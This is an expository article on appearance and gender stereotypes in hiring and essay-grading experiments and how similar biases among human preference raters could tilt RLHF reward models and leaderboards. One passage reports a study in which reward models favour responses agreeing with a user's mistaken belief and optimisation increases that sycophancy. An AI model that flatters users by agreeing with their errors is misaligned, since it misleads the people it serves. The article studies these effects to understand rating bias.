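# Appearance stereotypes in hiring evaluations and in human preference ratings of AI outputs

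## What preference raters do and how an appearance cue could reach them

An appearance stereotype is a belief about what a person is like, based on how they look. Psychologists have studied such beliefs for about a century. Some of the evidence comes from hiring experiments, which show that attaching a photograph to an otherwise unchanged résumé can change how competent an evaluator thinks the candidate is.

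AI companies depend on similar judgments. They ask people, called preference raters, to compare two or more outputs from a model and say which is best, and they use the answers to train and rank models. A response is any output being judged, whether text, speech or image. If a photograph can sway a hiring manager, something like it might sway a preference rater. That would be carry-over, meaning a bias known from hiring that also appears in preference ratings.

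There is an obvious difficulty, though. The manager sees a person. The preference rater often sees two blocks of text and nobody at all.

### How a choice becomes training data

The dominant method for training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank several responses to the same prompt. If more than one rater judged the same responses, the developers then combine their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Next, they fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response by how much people would like it. Finally, they adjust the original model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the same rankings.

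*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each record in such a dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and warns that these labels are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The record also omits the reason for the choice, so a rater who picks the first answer because it is correct produces the same data as one who picks it because the assistant's portrait looks trustworthy.

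Rating interfaces vary widely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an early Anthropic interface in which the rater chatted with a model and chose between two answers. ChatGPT has also shown ordinary users two answers to choose between, and the public site Arena lets visitors vote between models or declare a tie. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and the companies use the user's pick as training data. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Others show a single response with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

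AI models now do much of this rating too, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. Companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. A preference for certain faces would be an exception if many raters shared it, because it would bias the human data.

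### Halo effects and stereotypes

A competence rating is an evaluator's score for how able a person or system is. Such scores may reflect things other than ability. The best-known example is the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression on one trait to raise ratings of unrelated traits. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, illustrates it with data from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. One judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence and physique had a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That seems too high to reflect only a real link between the two traits.

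Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. This is hard to believe, but a correlation between ratings of personality and looks can't rule it out. Ratings of AI systems have the same ambiguity. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which analysed human ratings of 776 conversations with seven audio models, scores for response quality and task completion had a correlation of 0.79. The paper attributes this to good responses getting tasks done, which is plausible, but raters who let one overall impression influence both scores would produce a similar correlation.

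To separate the two, Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent, who acted warm and respectful in one and cold and rigid in the other. Each of 118 students saw one version. Their average liking for him, on an eight-point scale, was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his looks almost equally in both versions, so the difference came from what he said and how he said it.

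Most of the students denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms or accent. Those who saw the cold version got the causation backwards and reported that these traits had made them like him less. Asking preference raters why they chose a response is therefore a poor way to find out whether a cue influenced them.

That experiment showed that liking someone affects judgments of their looks. Carry-over requires looks to affect judgments of ability, and there is evidence for that too. *What is beautiful is still good* compared ratings of the same people's photographs with and without a beauty filter. Raters saw people as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy with the filter. In *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, Dion (1990) reviewed her well-known 1972 study and later work, and concluded that attractiveness mostly affects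 beliefs about social ease and social competence. A pretty face might therefore raise an assistant's score on friendliness more than its score on a subject such as tax law.

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like. It is narrower than a halo and can raise one rating while lowering another. In *Stereotypes*, an early study of the problem, Rice had people classify strangers from photographs and found that they relied on preconceived notions of how members of a race, class or occupation look. Unlike a halo, which needs only a generally good impression, a stereotype requires the evaluator to place the person in a group first, and a name or an accent can be enough for that.

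Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak version, people use a general impression to fill gaps in what they know. For example, if they like someone but know little about that person's honesty, they presume the person is honest. In the strong version, a general impression changes their judgment of something they have enough information to assess on its own merits. Most early experiments with photographs could show only the weak version, because participants had little besides the photograph to go on. A preference rater can see the whole response, so an appearance cue would seem to need the strong version to affect the rating. But a rater who can't tell whether a legal argument holds must also fill a gap, and in that case the weak version would be enough.

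### Two mechanisms

Suppose raters do favour responses that come with an attractive face. There are two quite different reasons why they might.

One way an appearance cue could affect ratings is through the rater's beliefs about who produced the work. The rater sees a face or a name, forms a view of that person's ability, and lets it influence how they judge the work. This is presumably what happens when a photograph changes a manager's opinion of a résumé. Because the face and the work are separate, an experimenter can change the face while keeping the work the same.

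The other reason is that the rater likes looking at the person depicted. Someone might ask an image generator for a picture of a nurse and get two, one with a better-looking nurse. Her face is part of the product, not a cue about who made it, so the rater can prefer it without believing anything about anyone's competence. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports such a preference, even where the image with the more attractive face was equally or less faithful.

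The hiring experiments are evidence about the first mechanism, in which appearance changes the rater's belief about the producer's competence. They provide little evidence about the second, in which the rater just enjoys the picture, which would exist even if nobody had ever held a stereotype about ability. Researchers could distinguish the two by collecting a competence rating along with the choice. The competence rating should rise with the preference under the first mechanism but need not under the second.

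The two also differ in how clearly they count as mistakes. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent the public. If a portrait changes a rater's verdict on whether an answer is correct, that is an error under the first two roles and hard to defend under the third. Pictures are a less clear case. If the company asked which image people like, raters who like the one with the handsome face have answered the question. The company goes wrong if it treats their answer as a measure of how well the model draws or follows instructions.

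### The routes by which a cue can arrive

A plain text comparison shows no face, so the hiring result cannot transfer to it unchanged. Raters would have to get social information from either an appearance cue (visible information about a person, such as face, age, skin colour or dress) or an identity cue (non-visual information that suggests a social group). These cues can reach raters by five main routes.

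- A face or name attached to the assistant. This is the nearest thing to a photograph on a résumé, because the cue belongs to the apparent producer of the work.
- A voice, if the assistant speaks. Listeners infer age, sex and origin from it. Their reactions are also easy to move: about half of Nisbett and Wilson's students found the Belgian's accent appealing when he was warm, and an overwhelming majority found it irritating when he was cold.
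- A dialect in the text itself. A response in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, suggests a speaker even though there isn't one.
- The user's self-description in the prompt. Here the cue is about the person asking. It could still change what a rater thinks a suitable answer looks like.
- People shown in generated images. This is the one route by which appearance enters the response itself, and the one where the second mechanism applies most directly.

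Replacing human raters with AI ones would not remove every way an appearance cue could affect ratings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model score the quality of business models and added one sentence to the prompt saying who backed the business. Scores were 12 to 13 points higher when the backer was Peter Thiel or Elon Musk than when it was an unknown name. This halo effect came from fame rather than looks, but a name alone was enough to produce it.

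### What a reward model learns from a tilted choice

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each response gets a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a larger gap in A's favour pushes the probability toward 100%. The developer trains the reward model so that these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. Solving the formula for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who chose A.

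When two responses are equally good and neither carries a cue, raters split 50–50 and the gap is zero. If adding a cue to response A moves the split to 55–45 in its favor, the gap becomes ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Leaderboards often express this gap in Elo ratings, which are scores computed from wins and losses in paired comparisons. A 400-point Elo difference corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the cue gives A a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points.

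Next, suppose one response is better and raters choose it in 60% of comparisons when there is no cue. This win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 in log-odds. If the weaker response carries the cue, the gap shrinks by 0.20 and the win rate falls to about 55%. If the better response carries it, the win rate rises to about 65%. Raters still choose the better response more often in both cases. A cue of this size matters most when the responses are close in quality, because it can then reverse which one raters choose more often. For example, a win rate of 53% would fall to about 48% if the weaker response carried the cue.

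The example assumes that the cue adds the same amount to the score whatever the quality of the work, which may be too simple. Nisbett and Wilson mention an essay experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) in which the writer's looks mattered more when the essay was poor. An average shift of five points could also mean either that every rater moved by five or that one in five moved by 25 and the rest didn't move. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a model of this kind for bias from stress among raters, rather than from appearance. In that model, the overall shift is the fraction of affected judgments times the size of the shift in each.

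The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so a cue that adds the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. For example, the same portrait above both answers could not directly affect the choice between them, though it could still raise the assistant's thumbs-up ratings or help it against a rival product with a different face. The user's self-description is also common to both responses, so it can matter only if it makes raters favour one kind of answer over another. Dialect or a picture could affect the choice directly, because it can appear in one response and not the other.

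### Why more raters do not cure it

Using enough raters removes some of these effects. If individual tastes differ at random, one rater's liking for beards cancels another's dislike of them. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard result that the average of m independent labels is an unbiased estimate of the average preference among raters, and that its variance falls in proportion to 1/m. Raters who click carelessly pull every result toward 50%, which shrinks the gaps between responses but doesn't favour either side.

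Averaging more labels does not remove a bias that raters share, because the bias is part of their average preference. With 100 independent labels on one pair of outputs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a shift from 50% to 55% is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the same shift looks like a reliable finding even though it comes from the bias.

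Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate this tilt from a second problem, which is that raters who share a workplace may judge alike. Such correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it reduces the amount of independent information. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a modest correlation of 0.1 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among preference raters, but averaging would not remove a tilt even if every rater worked alone.

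The standard formula, Bradley–Terry, does not protect against this either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that it treats all evaluators as equal. In the paper's hiring example, evaluators with a gender bias choose the man too often when comparing a man and a woman, and an ordinary fit attributes this to a difference in merit. The paper's remedy is to model a preference for one group explicitly, which is harder if only some raters have the bias and no one knows which. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the hidden types of rater behind them, and that identifying these types requires rankings of three or more responses.

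Training can then enlarge the tilt. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. In the idealised case Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through, a reward gap multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With a gap of 0.20, the odds rise by about a fifth when λ = 1 and more than sevenfold when λ = 0.1. Both values of λ are illustrative, and a real training run would not fully reach this idealised result.

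The best evidence that this happens in practice concerns flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They proved that, under stated assumptions, a systematic bias among raters toward agreeing answers produces a reward gap in favour of agreement, and that light optimisation against such a reward makes the model agree more. They also tested public reward models on prompts containing a user's error, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they generated many answers to those prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose as the number of answers increased. On the remaining prompts, where the correcting responses had the higher average score, the same procedure reduced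 agreement.

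## Managers rating résumés with photographs attached

Psychologists have run hiring experiments with photographs since the 1970s, so there are decent estimates of how much appearance can sway an evaluator. *Gender and Attractiveness Biases in Hiring Decisions* (Marlowe, Schneider and Nelson, 1996) is one of the more useful studies because its participants were managers rather than students. Each of 112 managers received four résumé sheets describing equally qualified candidates, and judged how suitable each candidate was for a job at a typical financial institution and how far that person would probably rise there. The attached photographs showed a highly attractive man, a highly attractive woman, and a man and a woman whose looks were slightly below average.

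The managers both rated and ranked the candidates. Ratings allow ties, so a manager who saw no difference could give all four people the same score. A ranking forces even a manager with no preference to choose an order, and that manager might use the photograph to decide. Marlowe and colleagues found clear attractiveness and gender biases in both measures. Managers therefore used appearance for more than breaking ties, since they gave better-looking candidates higher scores even when they could have scored everyone equally.

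Bias was generally smaller among the most experienced managers, but the less attractive women were at a disadvantage whatever the manager's experience. *The Influence of Physical Attractiveness on Promotion Recommendations* (Abel, Croysdale and Stiles, 2009) reports that managers thought these women less likely to reach an executive position than any of the other three candidates. Their photographs were only slightly below average in attractiveness, so fairly ordinary looks were enough to put them at a disadvantage.

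Researchers cannot randomly assign managers 20 years of experience. Experienced managers may have learned to discount a candidate's appearance, or they may have differed from novices before gaining that experience.

### The average effect of attractiveness

*The Effects of Physical Attractiveness on Job-Related Outcomes* (Hosoda, Stone-Romero and Coats, 2003) pools 27 experiments in which researchers varied a candidate's attractiveness and asked for a job-related judgment, such as a hiring decision or a performance evaluation. The meta-analysis expresses each result as d, the difference between the average scores of attractive and less attractive candidates divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. A d of 0 means no effect, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

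The average was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.41. Attractive candidates did better in 55 of the 62 comparisons, and dropping eight outliers lowered the average only slightly, to 0.34.

The effect was larger when each evaluator saw several candidates (d = 0.40) than when each saw one (0.26). Hosoda and colleagues think that seeing a plain face next to a handsome one exaggerates the difference. This is worrying for preference ratings, which often involve comparing two responses. But part of the gap may come from how the paper computed d. For experiments with several candidates per evaluator, it divided by the standard deviation of the differences between an evaluator's scores. When those scores are strongly correlated, this is smaller than the ordinary standard deviation, so d is larger even if the bias in points is the same.

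The same choice of denominator also makes the 0.40 easy to convert to a win rate. If the differences are normally distributed, a d of 0.40 means that about 66% of evaluators would score the attractive candidate above an equally qualified but less attractive one. That is a lead of roughly 110 Elo points, about three times the lead from a 55–45 split. The conversion is rough, and it applies to photographs that researchers picked because they differed a lot in attractiveness. Two professional headshots chosen at random would usually differ less.

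Attractiveness helped both men (0.40) and women (0.32), and the difference was not significant. It helped in both stereotypically male and female jobs, contrary to the "beauty is beastly" hypothesis that good looks hurt women who apply for masculine jobs. The effect was weaker in studies from 1995–1999 than in those from 1975–1984. Evaluators may have become more careful or better at guessing what the experiment was about.

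The 0.37 is probably too high, because researchers tend to publish large effects and abandon small or negative ones, so an average of published results overstates the true effect. Bortnikova, Havranek and Irsova (2024), in *Beauty and Professional Success*, corrected for this in research on looks and earnings, using 1,159 estimates from 67 studies. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in beauty went with 4.3% higher earnings or productivity, and their corrections cut this to 2.9% or less. They left out laboratory experiments, and they note that earlier meta-analyses, which mostly covered such experiments, had not corrected for publication bias. If correcting the results of the hiring experiments also cut their average by a third, the 0.37 would fall to about 0.25. This is a guess, but 0.25 is probably a safer estimate than 0.37.

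Bortnikova and colleagues also found that the remaining premium fell to about zero in studies that controlled for cognitive ability, except among sex workers. They conclude that beauty pays mainly because it is correlated with ability. If so, a manager who knows little about a candidate has some reason to treat good looks as weak evidence of intelligence. However, Feingold's (1992) meta-analysis, *Good-Looking People Are Not What We Think*, found that people see attractive people as more intelligent and more socially skilled, but that the measured links between looks and mental ability are generally trivial.

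Whether good-looking people are cleverer on average matters little for ratings of AI outputs, because a designer chooses the assistant's portrait and that choice has no connection to how well the model reasons. A preference rater who treats the portrait as evidence of ability is making a mistake, though a manager who treats a résumé photograph the same way might not be.

### Gender bias depends on the job

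The evidence on gender is less uniform. *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Stereotypes and Bias in Experimental Simulations* (Koch, D'Mello and Sackett, 2015) combined 136 effect sizes from experiments with 22,348 participants. Evaluators preferred men for male-dominated jobs, and this preference was stronger among male evaluators than female ones. Evaluators showed no strong preference for either gender in female-dominated or mixed jobs.

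In field experiments, too, the effect of an applicant's gender depends on the job. In an audit study, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. Employers usually learn the applicant's gender from the name, which is an identity cue. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 US audits with 243,202 applications and found no statistically significant gender discrimination overall, but the results varied by job and race. In female-dominated jobs, white women got more callbacks than white men, but Black women got no such benefit. Galos and Coppock (2023) likewise found that being a woman helps applicants in majority-female occupations and hurts them in majority-male ones.

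The direction of bias can also change over time. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) covers 85 audits from 1976 to 2020. Employers' preference for men in stereotypically male and mixed jobs had disappeared by 2009 and, if anything, slightly reversed after that. Discrimination against men in stereotypically female jobs stayed about the same. When 312 scientists and 499 members of the public predicted these results, both groups overestimated how much bias against women remained. This is a reason to be a little wary of expert intuition about which way preference raters lean.

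A common explanation is the lack-of-fit model, which the psychologist Madeline Heilman proposed in 1983. In this model, the evaluator compares a stereotype of the candidate with a picture of the job, and marks the candidate down when the two don't match. Applied to AI, the model implies that no face or voice is best for everything. A female voice might help an assistant when it answers questions about childcare but hurt it when it explains how to rebuild an engine. An average over both topics could then show no effect, much as Park and Oh's overall average did.

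### Whether hiring experience protects

Suppose a company hired only experienced preference raters. Would that get rid of the bias?

The meta-analyses suggest that professionals are somewhat less biased than students. In Hosoda and colleagues' data, the effect of attractiveness was about a fifth smaller for professionals (d = 0.31) than for students (d = 0.40). The difference was not statistically significant, and Hosoda and colleagues conclude that professionals are as susceptible as students. The comparison also confounds experience with setting, because every student experiment took place in a laboratory and every professional one in the field. Koch and colleagues report a clearer difference for gender bias, with experienced professionals favouring men for male-dominated jobs less than undergraduates or working adults did.

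Ni and Zayas (2023), in *Sexy social media photos disproportionately penalize female candidates' professional outcomes*, found no sign of even this partial protection. Across four studies, 813 participants chose between a man and a woman for a scholarship or a job after seeing pictures supposedly from the candidates' Instagram accounts. In the first three studies, each participant chose between two candidates shown in ordinary photographs, then between two new candidates shown in "self-sexualized" ones, in which both people dressed and posed to look sexy. Independent judges had rated the two kinds of photograph as similar in attractiveness and likeability. The researchers blurred the faces, so the appearance cue was mostly dress and pose.

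| Participants | Chose the woman, ordinary photographs | Chose the woman, sexualized photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 184 US students | 80% | 41% |
| 69 Chinese students | 65% | 25% |
| 360 people with hiring experience | 74% | 36% |

The drop was about 39 percentage points for both the US students and the people with hiring experience. For the people with hiring experience, that is a drop of about 1.7 in log-odds, compared with a change of 0.2 for a cue that moves an even split to 55–45.

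The fourth study showed each participant only one kind of photograph, so no one could feel free to pick a man because they had just picked a woman. It also gave the candidates exceptionally strong credentials, and the penalty for women remained. All 200 participants had hiring experience as well.

Some of these participants had limited hiring experience. In the third study, 80% made hiring decisions at least once or twice a year, which could still mean they hired infrequently. The participants also made a choice without rating competence, so they might have thought the woman less able, or just worried about what clients would say.

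*Attractiveness, gender, aptitude*, by Dose, Desrumaux and colleagues, reports a study of 58 recruiters in Paris and northern France who had six years of experience on average. Each recruiter rated eight doctors for a post as a surgeon or nutritionist. The résumés described similar training and experience but varied in the candidate's gender, the attractiveness of the photograph and the intelligence test result (high or moderate). The recruiters rated each candidate from 0 to 10 on nine scales, including "competent", "intelligent" and "agreeable", and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

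Attractive candidates averaged 6.7 and unattractive ones 6.0, a difference of about 0.7 points. Candidates with high test results averaged 6.8 and those with moderate results 5.9, a difference of about 0.9. An attractive doctor with a moderate result (6.3) was rated almost as high as an unattractive doctor with a high one (6.5). The photograph counted for nearly as much as the test result, even though the raters were professionals who had every reason to take the test seriously.

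The recruiters' scores also resembled Marlowe and colleagues' result for less attractive women. Gender seems to have mattered mostly among unattractive candidates, where women scored lower than men for the surgeon's post and higher for the nutritionist's. Attractive men and women got nearly the same scores for both posts.

One weakness is that the combined score includes agreeableness and honesty as well as competence. Ratings on the scales were so closely correlated that the recruiters were probably giving something like one overall impression nine times, which is the halo effect again. The study is good evidence that recruiters favour attractive people, but weaker evidence that they specifically think attractive people are more competent.

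Overall, experience probably shrinks the bias a bit. It would be a mistake to count on it to do more than that.

### When the candidate's record is strong

Good performance or adequate qualifications seem to offer more protection against this bias. Abel and colleagues describe an experiment by Chung and Leung (1988) in which executives considered employees for promotion. Attractiveness influenced the decision when the employee's performance was mediocre but made no significant difference when it was high. Ratings of competence and likeability followed a similar pattern. Dipboye and colleagues found in 1977 that students were more willing to hire attractive applicants, and to pay them more, when the applicants' qualifications were less than adequate but not when they were adequate.

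This looks like the weak halo effect, in which evaluators use a general impression to fill gaps in what they know. An excellent record leaves few gaps, but a mediocre one can mean that the person is limited, unlucky or about to improve, and evaluators use the face to help decide which.

Dose and colleagues expected an attractive photograph to help weaker candidates more, but they did not find this pattern. The advantage of an attractive photograph was 0.77 points for candidates with moderate test results and 0.67 for those with high ones, a difference well within chance. Every doctor in the study had finished 12 years of training and worked for three years, so none was inadequate. If attractiveness mattered only for weak candidates, it should have had very little effect here.

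Meta-analyses give mixed evidence on whether more information about applicants reduces bias. Hosoda and colleagues compared experiments that gave evaluators useful information, such as relevant work experience, with those that gave them less relevant details, such as hobbies. The effect of attractiveness was 0.34 with useful information and 0.44 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). They suspect that the difference is real and that their crude coding and limited data hid it. Koch and colleagues found that additional information did not consistently reduce gender bias, but that information clearly showing high competence did. That distinction seems right, because extra facts don't help much if the evaluator still can't tell whether the candidate is competent.

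Abel and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the beauty advantage is not universal. They asked 243 psychology students to consider an employee called Pat Smith for promotion to run a small consulting firm. Each student saw one photograph, of an attractive or unattractive man or woman, above the same description. Attractiveness had no direct effect on how likely the students were to promote Pat. They offered the attractive woman about $3,500 more in salary than the unattractive woman, but they rated the unattractive man as a better potential manager than the attractive man, 8.20 against 7.79 out of 10.

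The students' ratings of Pat's qualifications hardly varied, with averages between 8.03 and 8.26 across the four photographs. The attractive Pats scored higher on general impression, which covered traits such as friendliness and sincerity (7.12 against 6.66). Pat's description plainly met the requirements of the job, and the students could read it correctly even when they liked the face.

### Warnings fail and a pledge works, at least briefly

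The simplest fix would be to tell evaluators about the bias. Rohner, Waldén and colleagues (2013) tested this with 60 people in Sweden in *Reducing Physical-attractiveness bias in hiring decisions*. Participants read a job description for a programmer and rated 16 short CVs, half with an attractive photograph and half with an unattractive one. The researchers swapped the photographs between participants, so each CV appeared with both kinds. Before rating, half the participants read a note explaining that people judge attractive individuals more favourably and telling them not to consider attractiveness.

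The warning had no detectable effect. Both groups rated attractive applicants as more competent, warmer and more employable, and both said that looks had been a fairly unimportant consideration.

Attractiveness explained about 7% of the relevant variation in the programmers' competence ratings, compared with 50% for warmth and 38% for employability. Attractive programmers gained much more in employability ratings than in competence ratings. Employers may want colleagues who are pleasant as well as able, but the result suggests that a photograph can change the overall verdict on a candidate with little effect on the competence rating.

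Rohner and colleagues ran a second experiment with 90 people. One group rated themselves on five statements about being personally motivated to avoid prejudice against unattractive people. The only answers were "partly accurate", "quite accurate" and "very accurate", so everyone endorsed the statements at least partly. A second group just read the statements, and a third group did neither.

Reading the statements did not remove the bias, but rating them had a larger effect. The bias in employability disappeared, the bias in warmth shrank, and the bias in competence reversed, so that participants rated the unattractive applicants as more competent. The researchers explain this by people's desire to be consistent, since someone who has just declared a commitment to fairness would feel uncomfortable favouring the attractive applicants.

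The reversal is a reason for caution. A good remedy would give equally qualified people equal scores, and this one overcorrected. Participants may have worked out what the experiment was about and tried to look fair. Each group also had only 30 people. The task took 15 to 20 minutes, and someone who rates responses all day might forget the pledge within a few hours.

Koch and colleagues' meta-analysis gives some support to the idea that deciding carefully can reduce bias. Evaluators with a reason to do so tended to show less gender bias for male-dominated jobs. Just directing attention to qualifications seems to do less. Rohner and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which participants rated applicants' qualifications before deciding whom to hire but still favoured attractive applicants.

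### Competence, age and wealth in a photograph

People see more than attractiveness in a photograph. Some faces also look competent, though that quality is hard to define, and this impression may influence competence ratings more directly than attractiveness does.

Menegatti, Pireddu and colleagues (2021), in *The Ginevra de' Benci Effect*, gave 221 students in Bologna the same CV with different faces attached, all in grey T-shirts and with neutral expressions. The students rated how competent, moral and attractive the applicant looked and how likely they would be to select them for a part-time office job. Looking competent predicted selection for both men and women. Looking moral and attractive also predicted selection for women, through the overall impression the student formed, but not for men.

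These results are correlations between answers that the same student gave on the same questionnaire. A generous student may have given high marks for everything, which would produce a link between facial competence and selection even if the face had no influence. The experiments that assign an attractive or unattractive photograph at random don't have this problem.

In *Age Bias in Selection Decisions* (2017), Kaufmann, Krings and colleagues took photographs of people who looked about 30 and used software to make versions that looked about 50. They then combined each version with a stated age of 30 or 50. In a pretest, the older and younger versions had scored about the same for attractiveness and likeability. In the first study, 383 Americans each rated one applicant for a travel agent job. Older-looking applicants got lower hireability ratings because participants thought them less fit,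 a measure that included being intelligent and attentive as well as athletic.

Among applicants with a stated age of 50 and no other information about fitness, the younger-looking ones averaged 6.28 out of 7 for hireability and the older-looking ones 5.51. When the résumé mentioned a fifth-place finish in a marathon, the averages were 6.16 and 6.02, so a fact that contradicted the stereotype removed most of the gap. In a second study, human-resources professionals in Austria, Germany and Switzerland also penalized applicants for looking older, another case in which professional experience did not remove an appearance bias. The penalty was weaker for jobs with little customer contact.

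Clothes also affect how competent people look. In nine studies, Oh, Shafir and Todorov (2020) showed people the same faces above clothes that looked slightly richer or slightly poorer, and people judged the faces with richer clothes to be more competent. This happened even when people saw the picture for only about an eighth of a second, when they were told that the clothes were uninformative and asked to ignore them, and when they were offered money for accurate judgments. Together with the Swedish experiment, these results suggest that telling raters to ignore appearance is a weak safeguard.

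Photographs also influence real hiring decisions. Dose and colleagues cite a field experiment by Baert (2018), in which candidates with the most favourable Facebook profile picture got about 38% more interview invitations than those with the least favourable one. Freelance platforms are even closer to the situation of an AI assistant, because clients choose someone for a small remote task, often from a page showing several faces. In *Look the Part?*, Troncoso and Luo found that clients on one such platform, Freelancer.com, were more likely to hire freelancers who looked right for the job, over and above any effect of demographics or beauty. As the lack-of-fit model would suggest, looking right depends on the task, so a portrait that makes an assistant seem like a good programmer may not make it seem like a good poet.

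### What this predicts for preference raters

The hiring studies apply most directly to comparisons between two assistants with different portraits. If their responses are equally good and one portrait is much more attractive, Hosoda and colleagues' estimate for evaluators who see several candidates implies that the assistant with the more attractive portrait would win about 66% of the time. Reducing the effect by a third to account for publication bias lowers this to about 61%. The effect would probably be smaller in real products, since companies rarely give their assistants unattractive faces.

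A bias of that size would still matter for a leaderboard on which the top models are close. *Bias in Context* argues, from a meta-analysis and a wide range of hiring scenarios, that small biases in ratings can greatly affect who gets the job. When an evaluator has to pick one winner, the choice doesn't show that the loser was nearly as good.

The bias should be stronger for overall preference and friendliness than for accuracy. Rohner and colleagues found a small effect on competence ratings and large effects on warmth and employability ratings, and the students in Abel and colleagues' study barely changed their view of Pat's qualifications. An attractive portrait that raised an assistant's win rate but not its accuracy scores would fit this hiring evidence quite well. It would then be wrong to say that raters thought the attractive assistant was more competent.

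The quality of a response should also affect how much a portrait sways its rating, though the evidence is mixed. A portrait should do little for or against an obviously correct response, which resembles Chung and Leung's high performer. The risk of bias is greater when the rater can't check an answer, because even an excellent answer may then look to the rater much like a mediocre record looks to a manager. As models get better, more of their answers will be ones that raters can't check.

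Experienced raters will probably show somewhat less bias, and a warning in the instructions will probably make little difference. A short pledge at the start of a session might help, but someone should check that it doesn't make raters overcorrect.

These predictions assume that rating a response is enough like rating a person, but one difference could make them too high. A manager reading a résumé has to predict work that hasn't been done yet, and the photograph is one of the few things they can use to imagine it, while a preference rater can see the finished work. If appearance bias is mostly a way of guessing at future performance, much of it should disappear when raters can judge the work directly.

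## Essays graded with the writer's photograph attached

Essay experiments resemble preference rating more than hiring experiments do, because the evaluator judges finished work. The grader reads a text with a photograph of its supposed writer, and the researcher can change the photograph without changing the text.

Landy and Sigall (1974) ran the best-known of these experiments. Nisbett and Wilson considered it a stronger test than earlier work with photographs because it gave graders the whole essay. They added that the participants judged a product rather than one of the writer's traits, so it was not quite a study of the halo effect. This makes the experiment more useful for studying AI outputs, since preference raters also judge products.

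### Landy and Sigall's experiment

Sixty male undergraduates each read an essay that they believed a female student had written, and scored its quality from 1 to 9. Half the men got a well-written version and half a badly written one. In each half, ten men saw a photograph of an attractive woman, ten saw a photograph of an unattractive woman, and ten saw no photograph.

| Writer's photograph | Good essay | Poor essay |
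|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| None | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Unattractive | 5.9 | 2.7 |

The attractive writer scored 0.8 points higher than the unattractive one for the good essay and 2.5 points higher for the poor one. Among men who saw no photograph, the good essay scored 1.9 points higher than the poor one. The writer's appearance therefore made a bigger difference to the poor essay's score than the quality of the writing made when there was no photograph.

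Most of the gap came from lower scores for the unattractive writer. Compared with no photograph, an attractive photograph raised the good essay's score by 0.1 points and the poor essay's by 0.5, while an unattractive one lowered them by 0.7 and 2.0. If ratings of AI assistants followed this pattern, adding an attractive portrait would raise an assistant's ratings only a little, while adding an unattractive one could lower them considerably.

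The unattractive writer's good essay (5.9) still scored higher than the attractive writer's poor one (5.2), but the gap was 0.7 points, compared with 1.9 when no photograph was attached. A rater choosing between two responses that differed this much in quality would probably still pick the better one, but less reliably.

On average, the photograph made more difference to the poor essay's grades than to the good one's, but with ten men per group, the averages could easily be off by half a point. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the 2.5-point gap for the poor essay would be almost four standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The difference between the two gaps, 1.7 points, would be less than two standard errors. It is fairly safe to conclude that the photograph affected grades for bad writing, but whether it had less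 effect on grades for good writing is less certain.

### Women as graders and men as writers

All of Landy and Sigall's graders were men, and all of the supposed writers were women. Landy and Sigall may therefore have measured something closer to sexual attraction than a general belief that good-looking people write well.

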